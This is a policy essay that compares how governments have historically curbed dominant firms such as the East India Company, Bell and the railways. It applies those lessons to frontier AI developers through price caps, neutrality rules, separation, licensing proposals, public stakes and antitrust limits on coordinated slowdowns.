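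A crisis can also strengthen the firm. After the banking panic of 1772, leading figures in Britain thought the East India Company too important to fail, and one writer, Pownall, equated its collapse with "the ruin of the whole edifice of the British Empire". The rescue put the Company under public supervision but also gave it a new privilege in America through the Tea Act.

Bell and Standard Oil were solvent and very profitable when they were broken up, so governments can rein in a firm without a crisis. A crisis seems to matter most when the firm needs the state's money. Owners can put off that need if they find money elsewhere, and Thames Water's lenders have put it off with new loans.

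### What overseers know

In 1773 Parliament made the East India Company's directors hand over their letters about revenue, government and war. American utility commissions can read a company's accounts but still have to judge what return its shareholders would accept. Overseers of AI also have to make judgments that a company's records don't settle.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

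In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calls the removal irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. He notes that OpenAI and Google have released more data about how their staff use AI. Anthropic's reason has some merit, because publishing research methods could speed up the competition that worries its critics. Anthropic could avoid that problem by showing the evidence to a public body in confidence, but outsiders would then have to trust that body's interpretation. METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

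In the 1890s, the American railway commission lost its case over freight rates to Troy and Montgomery, Alabama, because the Supreme Court read the short-haul rule narrowly. The rates were already public, so more information would not have changed the outcome.

### Who pushes for reform

Rivals and large customers have done more than the general public to bring dominant firms under control. Manchester manufacturers and Liverpool merchants led the campaign against the East India Company's monopoly on trade with India, MCI broke into Bell's long-distance business, and China's state banks complained about the risks Ant left them with. Each had far more at stake than a single household, which is also why Stigler expected companies to out-lobby consumers.

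Rivals of a dominant firm often lose at first. In 1730 merchants from London, Bristol and Liverpool proposed a new company that would control the Asian trade and license individual traders for a fee. They offered to take over the £3.2 million that the state owed the East India Company, at a lower interest rate. Bogart reports that the House of Commons rejected the petition by 223 votes to 138. The Company kept its monopoly, but the rival bid probably helped the state get better terms from it.

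The Grange farmers are the main exception, though most of the price caps they won did not last. In the English water industry, where a rival can't lay a second set of pipes, the pressure comes largely from campaigners and MPs.

Reform tends to help the people who pushed for it. British exporters gained when the East India Company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813, while Bengal's taxpayers, who had no part in the negotiations, went on paying the Company.

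### Fallbacks and formal powers

Chinese regulators could be firm with Ant because banks and WeChat Pay could do much of its work. British ministers have been able to seek special administration for a water company since 1989 but have never done so, partly because they fear what would follow. In 1781 Lord North could legally have let the East India Company's charter lapse, but he had nobody else to defend India.

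In 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with SpaceX. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, then threatened to retire the company's Dragon capsule, which, as Marcuzzi and Terzi explain, would in effect have cut the government off from the International Space Station. The government had the formal power to cancel the contracts, but doing so could have done it more harm than good.

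For the railways, formal powers made a bigger difference than the state's ability to run the service itself. The American government was no better able to run trains in 1906 than in 1905, yet once the Interstate Commerce Commission could set maximum rates, it held prices down for years. A railway couldn't move its tracks or afford to stop its trains, so it had to obey a valid order. The state's ability to do without a firm matters more when the firm can credibly threaten to stop supplying.

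### Why eight cases prove little

Most of these firms are famous partly because a government eventually curbed them, and that can make a pattern look stronger than it is. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 of 100 dominant firms had been through a financial crisis, and that governments curbed 8 of those 80 and 2 of the other 20. The chance of being curbed was 10 per cent with or without a crisis. But someone who looked only at the 10 curbed firms would see that 8 had been through a crisis, and might wrongly conclude that crises make curbs more likely.

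A fair test would therefore need to include firms that nobody curbed, as well as firms such as Nokia that lost their position to competitors. SpaceX may turn out to belong in the first group. Marcuzzi and Terzi estimate that its share of the mass launched into orbit rose from below 10 per cent in 2014 to nearly 80 per cent in 2025, and they think the US government has little incentive to restrain it.

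Eight cases are also too few to test six patterns, and they are not independent. Five are American, the cases against Standard Oil, Bell and Google all rested on the Sherman Act, and Vail's offer resembled the one Insull had made about ten years earlier. Two of the intervals in the table are still open, because Google and the water companies may still face a breakup or a takeover.

War and depression make causes harder to separate. The United States took over its railways and telephones during the First World War, and Congress passed the communications and holding-company laws during the Great Depression. Insull's collapse may have mattered less to the 1935 Act than the wider anger at business. Governments can use these patterns to see what might go wrong, but not to estimate how likely it is.

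### Where AI developers differ

No frontier AI developer has a monopoly. In early 2024 Lawrence, then policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, compared AI models with telephone networks in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* Both cost a great deal to build and much less to offer to one more customer. Several mobile networks still compete in the United States, and he expected that several model developers could too. So far he has been right. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it had a deal with OpenAI within hours. Competition makes it easier for the state to replace a developer, but it also makes each developer reluctant to accept a burdensome rule that its rivals can avoid.

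AI models can also be dangerous in themselves. Older firms did most of their harm through high prices, refusal to serve or neglect, although the East India Company's wars and the water companies' sewage are exceptions. Lawrence points out that a telephone network only carries what people say to each other, while an AI model produces the content. American mobile operators answer thousands of requests a day from police and other agencies for information about their users, whereas an AI developer may have to refuse a user who asks for help with a weapon. With more developers, there are more places where that refusal can fail. Lawrence thinks strong security is compatible with many competitors, but achieving both in telephones took detailed laws and years of investment by companies and the government.

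American telephone companies mostly served one country, which made it simpler for them to work with the police. AI developers sell worldwide, so the European Union can impose legal duties on American companies, and an American export order can cut off customers everywhere from a model. Foreign customers have no vote in the United States, but they are much better off than Bengal's taxpayers were because they can switch to another model.

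When the American government took over the railways in 1917, it got tracks and trains that could not be moved out of its reach, and it kept most of the managers. An AI developer's data centres are also fixed in place, like the mine in Vernon's obsolescing bargain, and a government could copy the developer's model and go on using it. But the copy would soon be out of date, and the few researchers who know how to train its successor could resign.

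### What speed does to a five-year lawsuit

Lawrence observes that OpenAI went from its first GPT model to GPT-4 in five years, while telephone networks get a major upgrade once or twice a decade. This speed affected the Google search case, where generative AI became a central issue only after the trial.

METR measures progress by the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026, it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length would double about 17 times during a five-year lawsuit.

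| Episode | Length | Doublings at one every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 withdrawn from the market | 18 days | 0.2 |
| Jack Ma's speech to Ant's restructuring plan | 5½ months | 1.5 |
| A five-year lawsuit | 60 months | 17 |
| Interstate Commerce Act to Hepburn Act | 19 years | 63 |

This is arithmetic, not a forecast. Seventeen doublings multiply the length of a task by about 130,000, and 63 would multiply it by more than nine quintillion, which has no practical meaning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) also reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

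The doubling time is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A change of that size would mean 15 to 19 doublings during a five-year case. The task lengths were much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

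Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the models than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so part of the early progress was easier than the trend line suggests.

Naam's objection is about real work, which is messier than a test with checkable answers. He compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

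Even if the length of real work tasks that AI models could handle doubled only once a year, it would grow 32-fold during a five-year case. The court would then have to write a remedy for products that hardly resembled those in the complaint. Judge Mehta had to do this in 2025, when he extended his limits on Google's contracts to the Gemini app, which did not exist when the government sued.

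## Price control, open access and separation applied to AI developers

Lawmakers could set rules in advance that cap AI developers' prices, make developers serve other businesses on equal terms, or stop them from owning certain related businesses. Setting such rules in advance spares the government a five-year lawsuit. Governments designed these rules for firms whose customers had nowhere else to go, so their value depends partly on whether AI developers' customers also lack alternatives.

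### How much competition there is

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, written when OpenAI was the clear market leader, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because training a model costs a lot and answering each additional question costs little. They expected one or a few leading producers, with strong competition among less capable models.

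Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A single firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Estimates for AI models fall on both sides of that line. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, estimates the index at about 1,150 from traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reached 13 per cent. It calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated" because it uses an older threshold of 2,500 for high concentration.

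*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, of what businesses spend on access to models. The analysis gave Anthropic 40 per cent of this spending, OpenAI 27, Google 21 and Meta 8. Those four shares alone produce a concentration index above 2,800. OpenRouter's data probably understates concentration because the service attracts customers who like to switch models. The spending figures better describe businesses that have built products on one model.

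Ramzanali and Rajan warn that even if the leading developer changes often, the result can be a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader exploits its position for a few months. This is a real danger for customers who need longer to switch than the lead lasts, but customers who can switch in a week are much better off than Bell's telephone customers were.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit a developer's power further because nobody can withdraw a copy that a customer already has. In 2024 Narechania and Sitaraman doubted that open models would provide much competition, noting that the free operating system Linux never displaced Windows on personal computers. DeepSeek's rise counts against that prediction. But *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes too far in calling models a commodity. Businesses still spend most of their AI model budgets on three companies'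 closed models although they could download others for free, so they evidently see a difference.

Supply is much more concentrated further up the chain. Akimitsu's index is 1,410 for cloud computing, 8,100 for advanced chip packaging and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips. A single company outside the United States makes those machines, and rules on AI developers would not apply to it.

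### Price control

In Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), Matt Huber and Holly Buck call for regulating AI as a utility, including reasonable prices. Narechania and Sitaraman see price rules as a complement to open access, because a developer could otherwise shut out a customer by charging more than it could afford. Vipra and Korinek would consider a price cap if a monopolist held back supply to raise prices.

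The utility formula covers operating costs, depreciation and a return on capital. Suppose a commission applied it to a developer that spends $3 billion training a model that is useful for one year and $4 billion running it. The table compares the training run with a $3 billion power station that lasts 30 years. All these figures are invented.

| First-year charge to customers | AI model | Power station |
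|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $3 billion | $100 million |
| Return at 10% | $300 million | $300 million |
| Total capital cost | $3.3 billion | $400 million |

Electricity companies and their customers argue so much about the return because it makes up three-quarters of the power station's capital cost. It makes up only about a tenth of the model's, so a commission would mainly have to judge whether the developer needed to spend $3 billion on training. Few outsiders could tell whether a $2 billion run would have done nearly as well.

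A rate case often takes most of a year. If a model is sold for one year, the developer applies on the day of release and the commission decides nine months later, the new price lasts three months. A 20 per cent cut would then save customers about 5 per cent over the model's life.

The commission also has to forecast sales, because it sets the price by dividing the company's costs by its expected sales. An article in American Affairs calls this "one big division problem". The developer needs $7.3 billion, including the $4 billion for running the model. If the commission expects it to process 1,000 trillion tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for, the price is $7.30 per million. If customers use twice as many, running costs double to $8 billion and the developer collects $14.6 billion against costs of $11.3 billion. The extra $3.3 billion pays for the training run a second time.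 Electricity sales rarely double in a year, but Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than that.

When regulators allow electricity companies a higher return than investors require, the companies gain by building more. Regulating AI developers the same way could speed up the race to build stronger models. If a developer's allowed return were two percentage points above what investors required, each additional $3 billion spent on training would earn its owners an extra $60 million, and customers would bear the risk of failure.

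Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, warns that such control protects the companies it covers. He quotes Alfred Kahn, the economist who helped abolish the federal board that regulated airlines. Kahn thought that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to identify the public interest with that of the existing companies. Thierer was writing mainly against public stakes in AI companies, and he accepts generally applicable rules. But his warning applies strongly to price control, because a commission that sets a developer's income has to keep it solvent. Commissions don't always favor the companies they regulate, though. The American railway commission refused rate increases for years before 1917.

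No cap limits the price of using AI models, yet *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that it has fallen while training costs have soared. Models that cost 10 per cent more to train sold for only about 4 per cent more, because developers could spread the cost over more users. But falling prices do not prove that competition is working, because a monopolist may also cut its price when its costs fall. In the invented example, doubling sales cuts the cost per million tokens from $7.30 to $5.65. A developer that then charged $6.50 would be both lowering its price and overcharging.

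Profits are a better test, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing billions of dollars a year when Ramzanali and Rajan wrote. The companies could be discounting to attract customers they plan to charge more later. Vipra and Korinek suggest that competition authorities regularly collect developers' cost figures, which would show whether this is happening. This is a less burdensome precaution than a price cap, which no current evidence justifies. A cap would also do nothing about misuse, and if it made a dangerous model cheaper, more people would use it.

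### Open access

In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude, for $3 billion. Within a month Anthropic, which also sold its own coding assistant, gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some of Windsurf's users left, and the OpenAI deal collapsed. Google then hired Windsurf's leaders, and another company bought what remained.

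Ramzanali and Rajan, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, use this case to argue for neutrality. Their rule takes its wording from the Communications Act of 1934. A developer that sells access to its model could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions, and it would have to treat its own products like any other customer. It could still charge more for faster service. Their sample bill would also bar developers from charging fees for switching to another model and from using a customer's private business information to compete with that customer. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026), co-written with Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the same argument.

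Ramzanali and Rajan say that their rule would have kept Claude available to Windsurf. A court might disagree, because a start-up about to join Anthropic's main competitor is not obviously similar to an independent one. American courts are also reluctant to make companies deal with their rivals. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) cites the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision, which arose from the telephone access rules. Windsurf had many other models to offer, so a few months' notice might have prevented much of the harm with far less litigation.

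Subtle discrimination against a competitor would be harder to detect than a public cut-off, because a developer could answer the competitor's requests a little more slowly and blame a shortage of computing power. Besanson and Celani propose an audit that sends similar requests through the developer's own product and through outside customers' accounts, from the same region and at the same service level. An unexplained gap of more than 15 per cent over a week, in either the slowest response times or the share of refused requests, would trigger an inquiry.

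They would impose these duties only on a company that many products depend on and that competes with those products. The Vanderbilt bill covers anyone who offers a model, however small, so it would burden newcomers with no market power to abuse. The economic case for intervention also needs more work. A companion paper, also called *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), models when discrimination is profitable, but it assumes one dominant supplier, and businesses had three major ones in April 2026.

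#### Refusing dangerous users

A duty to serve everyone can still allow a developer to refuse someone who wants help with a weapon. Carriers' duties have always had exceptions, and the Vanderbilt proposal includes several, for foreign adversaries, people under sanctions, and malicious or illegal activity. However, one clause needs to be redrafted. Read literally, it says that the law does not require a developer to "protect against" malicious activity, when it should say that the law does not prevent a developer from doing so.

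Lawful but risky uses are a harder problem. The rule would probably have allowed Anthropic to keep its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, as long as they applied to every similar customer. It is less clear whether Anthropic could have given Mythos only to selected organisations, because the bill treats access to new versions as part of equal service. A security company left off the list could sue, and Anthropic would have to show that the selection was a reasonable precaution.

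Developers could also use safety as an excuse to refuse customers. Published standards for refusals, like those the Federal Communications Commission set for telephone equipment, would make such excuses easier to spot, but would also help criminals learn what to avoid. The Vanderbilt bill does not settle who would write or enforce these standards. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for Congress to create an expert agency instead of stretching laws written for other industries.

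#### Free speech

As Lawrence noted, an AI model produces content instead of only carrying it. A neutrality rule could therefore conflict with the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which limits the government's power to control speech. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, but in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as protected expression.

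A neutrality rule is easier to defend in court when it governs price, speed and access than when it governs a model's answers. A law that ordered a developer to answer certain political questions, or to remove its model's refusals, would invite a much stronger legal challenge. The distinction is not always clear, since a developer could argue that choosing its customers is also a form of expression.

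Ramzanali told a Senate committee that telecoms lessons are "far from perfect analogs" for AI (*Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026). Neutrality rules protect start-ups from favouritism, but they do not stop a developer from raising everybody's price or releasing a dangerous model to all its customers on equal terms.

### Separation and breakup

#### Cloud and model

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out computing power, develop models and sell applications. Several also own stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation that found a large cloud company had pushed a start-up back in the queue for chips to serve a model developer it had partnered with. Amazon had a similar conflict of interest when it warned officials about Fable 5.

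Narechania and Sitaraman propose barring cloud companies from owning businesses in the layers above them, such as model developers, as Congress barred railways from carrying their own coal. Their best argument is that an official can see whether a cloud company owns a model developer, but has to examine millions of transactions to see whether it favours one. Congress would also have to avoid the loophole that let railways keep carrying their coal by putting their mines in a separate company.

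Several proposals would apply separation to AI companies. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress from Seattle, proposed in October 2026 that no company be allowed to own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. Her plan would also bar AI companies from search and social media, so Google could not keep both its search engine and its Gemini models. The plan is a framework, not yet a bill, and does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

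Separation would cut developers off from some of their richest investors. Anthropic's record share sale suggests that a leading developer can raise money elsewhere, at least in a strong market, but a newcomer might not be able to. A separated developer would still need the cloud company's computers. If three cloud companies served every developer, each could charge more or ration supply without owning any developer, so separation would probably need equal-access rules too. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* compares the cloud with railways, which had to publish their rates.

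#### Model and applications

A ban on owning applications would have removed Anthropic's incentive to favour its own coding assistant over Windsurf. But the ban would be very hard to define, because a model that writes a whole program on request is already most of a coding assistant, whereas a telephone is clearly distinct from a telephone line. OpenAI might have to sell ChatGPT, and its researchers would lose direct contact with the people who use their models. Neutrality rules are harder to enforce, but they would not require anyone to define where a model ends and an application begins.

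#### Splitting a developer in two

Vipra and Korinek regard breakup as a last resort, and the breakups they describe separate a firm's functions. Splitting one developer into two competitors would be a different step with a different risk. Standard Oil's successors each took different refineries, but both halves of an AI developer could keep a full copy of its best model. The halves would have to divide its researchers and computing power.

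If a leading developer were split in two and each half could still afford the next training run, the race would have one more competitor, and thieves could steal the model from two places. If neither half could afford it, a rival would take the lead. Splitting every leading developer at once would keep an American rival from taking the lead, but not a Chinese one.

Vipra and Korinek describe the same trade-off. Competition tempts developers to skimp on safety, and a few developers are easier to monitor than many. But a dominant developer has more money to spend on stronger models and more influence over its regulators. With at least three strong suppliers already, splitting one of them would add little competition, and the added safety risk would probably outweigh that gain. Separating a cloud company from a model developer carries less of this risk, because it changes who owns the developer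 without creating another one.

### Which kinds of leverage the tools reach

The tools would affect a developer's economic and political leverage differently.

| Tool | Effect on a developer's economic leverage | Effect on its political leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Price cap | Almost none, since it can still hold back its next model | May increase it, by giving the developer a commission to win over |
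| Open access | Limits its power over businesses that build on its model | Little, though start-ups gain a legal claim against it |
| Separating cloud from model | Reduces the cloud company's power more than the developer's | Shrinks the largest companies, which can still lobby together |
| Separating model from applications | Weakens its motive to harm dependent businesses | Some reduction, for the same reason |
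| Splitting a developer | Gives customers and the state another supplier, if both halves survive | Some reduction, unless the halves want the same laws |

Price control, open access and separation mostly protect businesses from AI developers. Only separation directly strengthens the government's fallback if a developer refuses its terms. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* describes how the Pentagon already uses competition to strengthen its position, keeping several suppliers so that it can credibly threaten to drop one. Access and price rules would not help if every leading developer refused the same contract term, because each would be treating its customers alike and so obeying the neutrality rule.

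## Licences, public stakes and state takeover applied to AI developers

A licence, a controlling public shareholding or outright ownership could let a government stop a developer from training or releasing a dangerous model, while price caps, open access and separation would not. Two of the leading developers have asked for government checks, though they disagree about how strong these should be.

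### What OpenAI and Amodei proposed

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint published on 2 June, proposes that the most capable models undergo federal tests before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run the tests and recommend fixes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents and protect their unreleased models from theft.

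Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology critique with the same title as the blueprint, points out that such a check constrains developers only as far as the evaluator has the capacity to test their models. If CAISI could test four models in a quarter and developers submitted six, two could reach the public untested. OpenAI did ask Congress to give CAISI money, staff and secure computers before giving it the job. Without a deadline, a slow agency could hold up a harmless product for months.

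Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in June and called for compulsory tests for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter *AI* that the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

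| | OpenAI, June 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When checks begin | Before public release, with periodic assessments as well | When a frontier model starts training or internal use |
| Who tests | CAISI and outside assessors it certifies | The government or licensed outside testers, plus evaluators working inside the company |
| Power to block | None | Can block both releases and internal training |
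| Using a new model to help build the next | Developers measure and report progress | Developers wait 60 to 90 days |
| State laws | Federal law overrides state laws on the same risks | States can go further in most areas |

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one with less and less human involvement. It would give people time to examine a new model before it influences its successor. A wait of 60 to 90 days is about half to four-fifths of METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months. Progress would continue during the wait because researchers could keep using the previous model, losing only the extra help that the new one could have given.

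An inspector would need access to a company's internal systems to tell which model its researchers were using. Amodei's outline therefore includes outside evaluators with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic has started its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days, about an eighth of a doubling time.

OpenAI has since moved closer to Amodei's position. On the day his essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

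Under Amodei's version, any developer could apply for a licence to train or release a model, and none would gain a territory or an assured profit. The East India Company and the English water companies, by contrast, received exclusive rights for decades. Each new model would also need its own permission, so a regulator would deal with a leading developer every few months, whereas Parliament could reconsider the East India Company's charter every twenty years.

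### Would a licence protect the companies that asked for it?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If complying cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), that would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $200 million a year.

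That start-up would pay nothing if the law covered only frontier developers, so the objection depends largely on where lawmakers draw the line. Sacks criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in training. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. A higher threshold would spare more small companies. But developers keep finding ways to build stronger models with less computing, so a fixed threshold could soon miss dangerous ones. Safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A law could use computing as a first filter, followed by tests of what a model can do.

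Some on the left also distrust the developers' motives. In the *New Republic* article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei's essay. Investors may have expected the rules to hurt smaller rivals more than Anthropic, as Sacks does, or they may have doubted that Congress would pass them, and one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

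Samuel Insull in electricity and Theodore Vail in telephones both asked for regulation that would keep competitors out, which gives the capture objection some support. Amodei's proposal does not include an exclusive right, so developers would have less to gain from capture. The testers are a more likely weak point. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it the next year, and evaluators who work inside a developer may hope for a job there. A regulator could reduce the first problem by assigning auditors and charging developers for them.

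A second overseer also helps, as federal investigators did in the FirstEnergy case. OpenAI's plan would give up part of that protection by overriding state laws on frontier risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic wanted federal law to override state law only on the specific safety functions the federal law covered. Amodei now wants federal law to be mostly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Fifty sets of rules could be costly to follow, but so far the states have done most of the regulating.

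Parekh notes that Congress may be more willing to act in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. The president could still veto a bill, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto to favour lighter rules.

### Why developers cannot simply agree to slow down

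*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks has asked why AI companies need Washington's permission to slow down at all. A single company can slow down without it, as Anthropic did when it postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival.

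If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would fall behind the others, but their agreement could violate American antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to offer less than they otherwise would look like a cartel. A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. An engineers' society that had barred its members from competing on price argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings, but in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that companies cannot defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

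On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and the heads of the other leading developers publicly agreed. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), all of this happened within nine hours. Six days later four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed national class of subscribers. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement that will reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

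Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and, in his essay, asked the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because rivals may lawfully reach the same decision separately. Public statements on the same day suggest an agreement, but a court could read them as four separate opinions. The plaintiffs will also have to show how a slower pace harmed customers paying for a chatbot that may have improved anyway. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because companies that lose an antitrust suit pay three times the damage.

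The subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Courts protect that kind of cooperation. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of railways that had campaigned together for laws against their trucking competitors.

On 29 September the developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. The government's approval does not by itself protect them from a lawsuit. The Defense Production Act provides a limited antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that officials supervise. But Congress wrote the Act mainly to increase production, so a court might not accept that defence for an agreement to slow production down.

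A law that made every frontier developer wait would be the best answer to Sacks's question. It would avoid the problem because each developer would be obeying the government and none would need a promise from its rivals. The law would not bind developers in China, and Amodei proposes seeking an understanding with the Chinese government while keeping American controls on chip exports.

### A public shareholding

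Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on AI companies, paid in shares. The public's shares would carry votes and seats on the companies' boards. Altman has reportedly suggested a public stake of about 5 per cent.

The table applies both of these to Anthropic at its first-day value of about $1.75 trillion, assuming the Sanders tax would give the public half the company. The last column adds the public's share of profit to the 21 per cent federal corporate tax, which already gives the government a share of profits.

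| Public stake | Value | Value per US resident | Public's share of each extra dollar of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | 21 cents |
| 5% | About $88 billion | About $260 | 25 cents |
| 50% | $875 billion | About $2,600 | 60 cents |

People disagree about whether a shareholder state would restrain a company or favour it. With half the votes and some board seats, the government could insist on a safer release, but it would lose money if the release were delayed. If a three-month delay reduced Anthropic's profit by $4 billion, the public would lose about $0.8 billion with no stake and $2.4 billion with half. The British state had a similar conflict of interest after 1769, when its payments from the East India Company depended on the Company's dividend. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's warning about mixing the roles of company and state is therefore a stronger objection to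 the Sanders bill than to a 5 per cent stake.

The United States has had mixed results from taking stakes in companies. The government took about 60 per cent of General Motors in the 2009 rescue, mostly stayed out of its management, and lost about $10 billion when it sold its shares. When federal regulators pursued Toyota over safety defects in 2010, some critics suspected them of helping the government's own carmaker, though nobody proved it. In August 2025 the government took about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel in return for grants. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

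The state would have less of a conflict of interest as owner and regulator if its shares in AI developers carried no votes. A public fund could hold the shares and distribute the dividends, much as Alaska distributes income from its oil wealth, while a regulator with no shares decided whether a model was safe. By contrast, the Chinese state has taken small stakes in internet companies, where a 1 per cent holding with a board seat gives officials influence but little income.

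A 5 per cent stake might help share the gains from AI, but it would not constrain the developers, because the other owners could outvote the government. A 50 per cent stake would face a challenge in court. The companies could argue that taking half their shares is a seizure of property rather than a tax, or that a tax on property must be divided among the states in proportion to their population, as the US Constitution requires of "direct" taxes. They might not win, but their investors would have a strong incentive to sue.

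### Buying or seizing a developer

The government can take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, usually the market price. Buying Anthropic at $1.75 trillion would cost about a quarter of annual federal spending, which is roughly $7 trillion, and nearly twice the defence budget. Reluctant shareholders normally get a premium in a private takeover, and a 30 per cent premium would raise the price to almost $2.3 trillion. The government would also take on about $895 billion of the company's future spending commitments.

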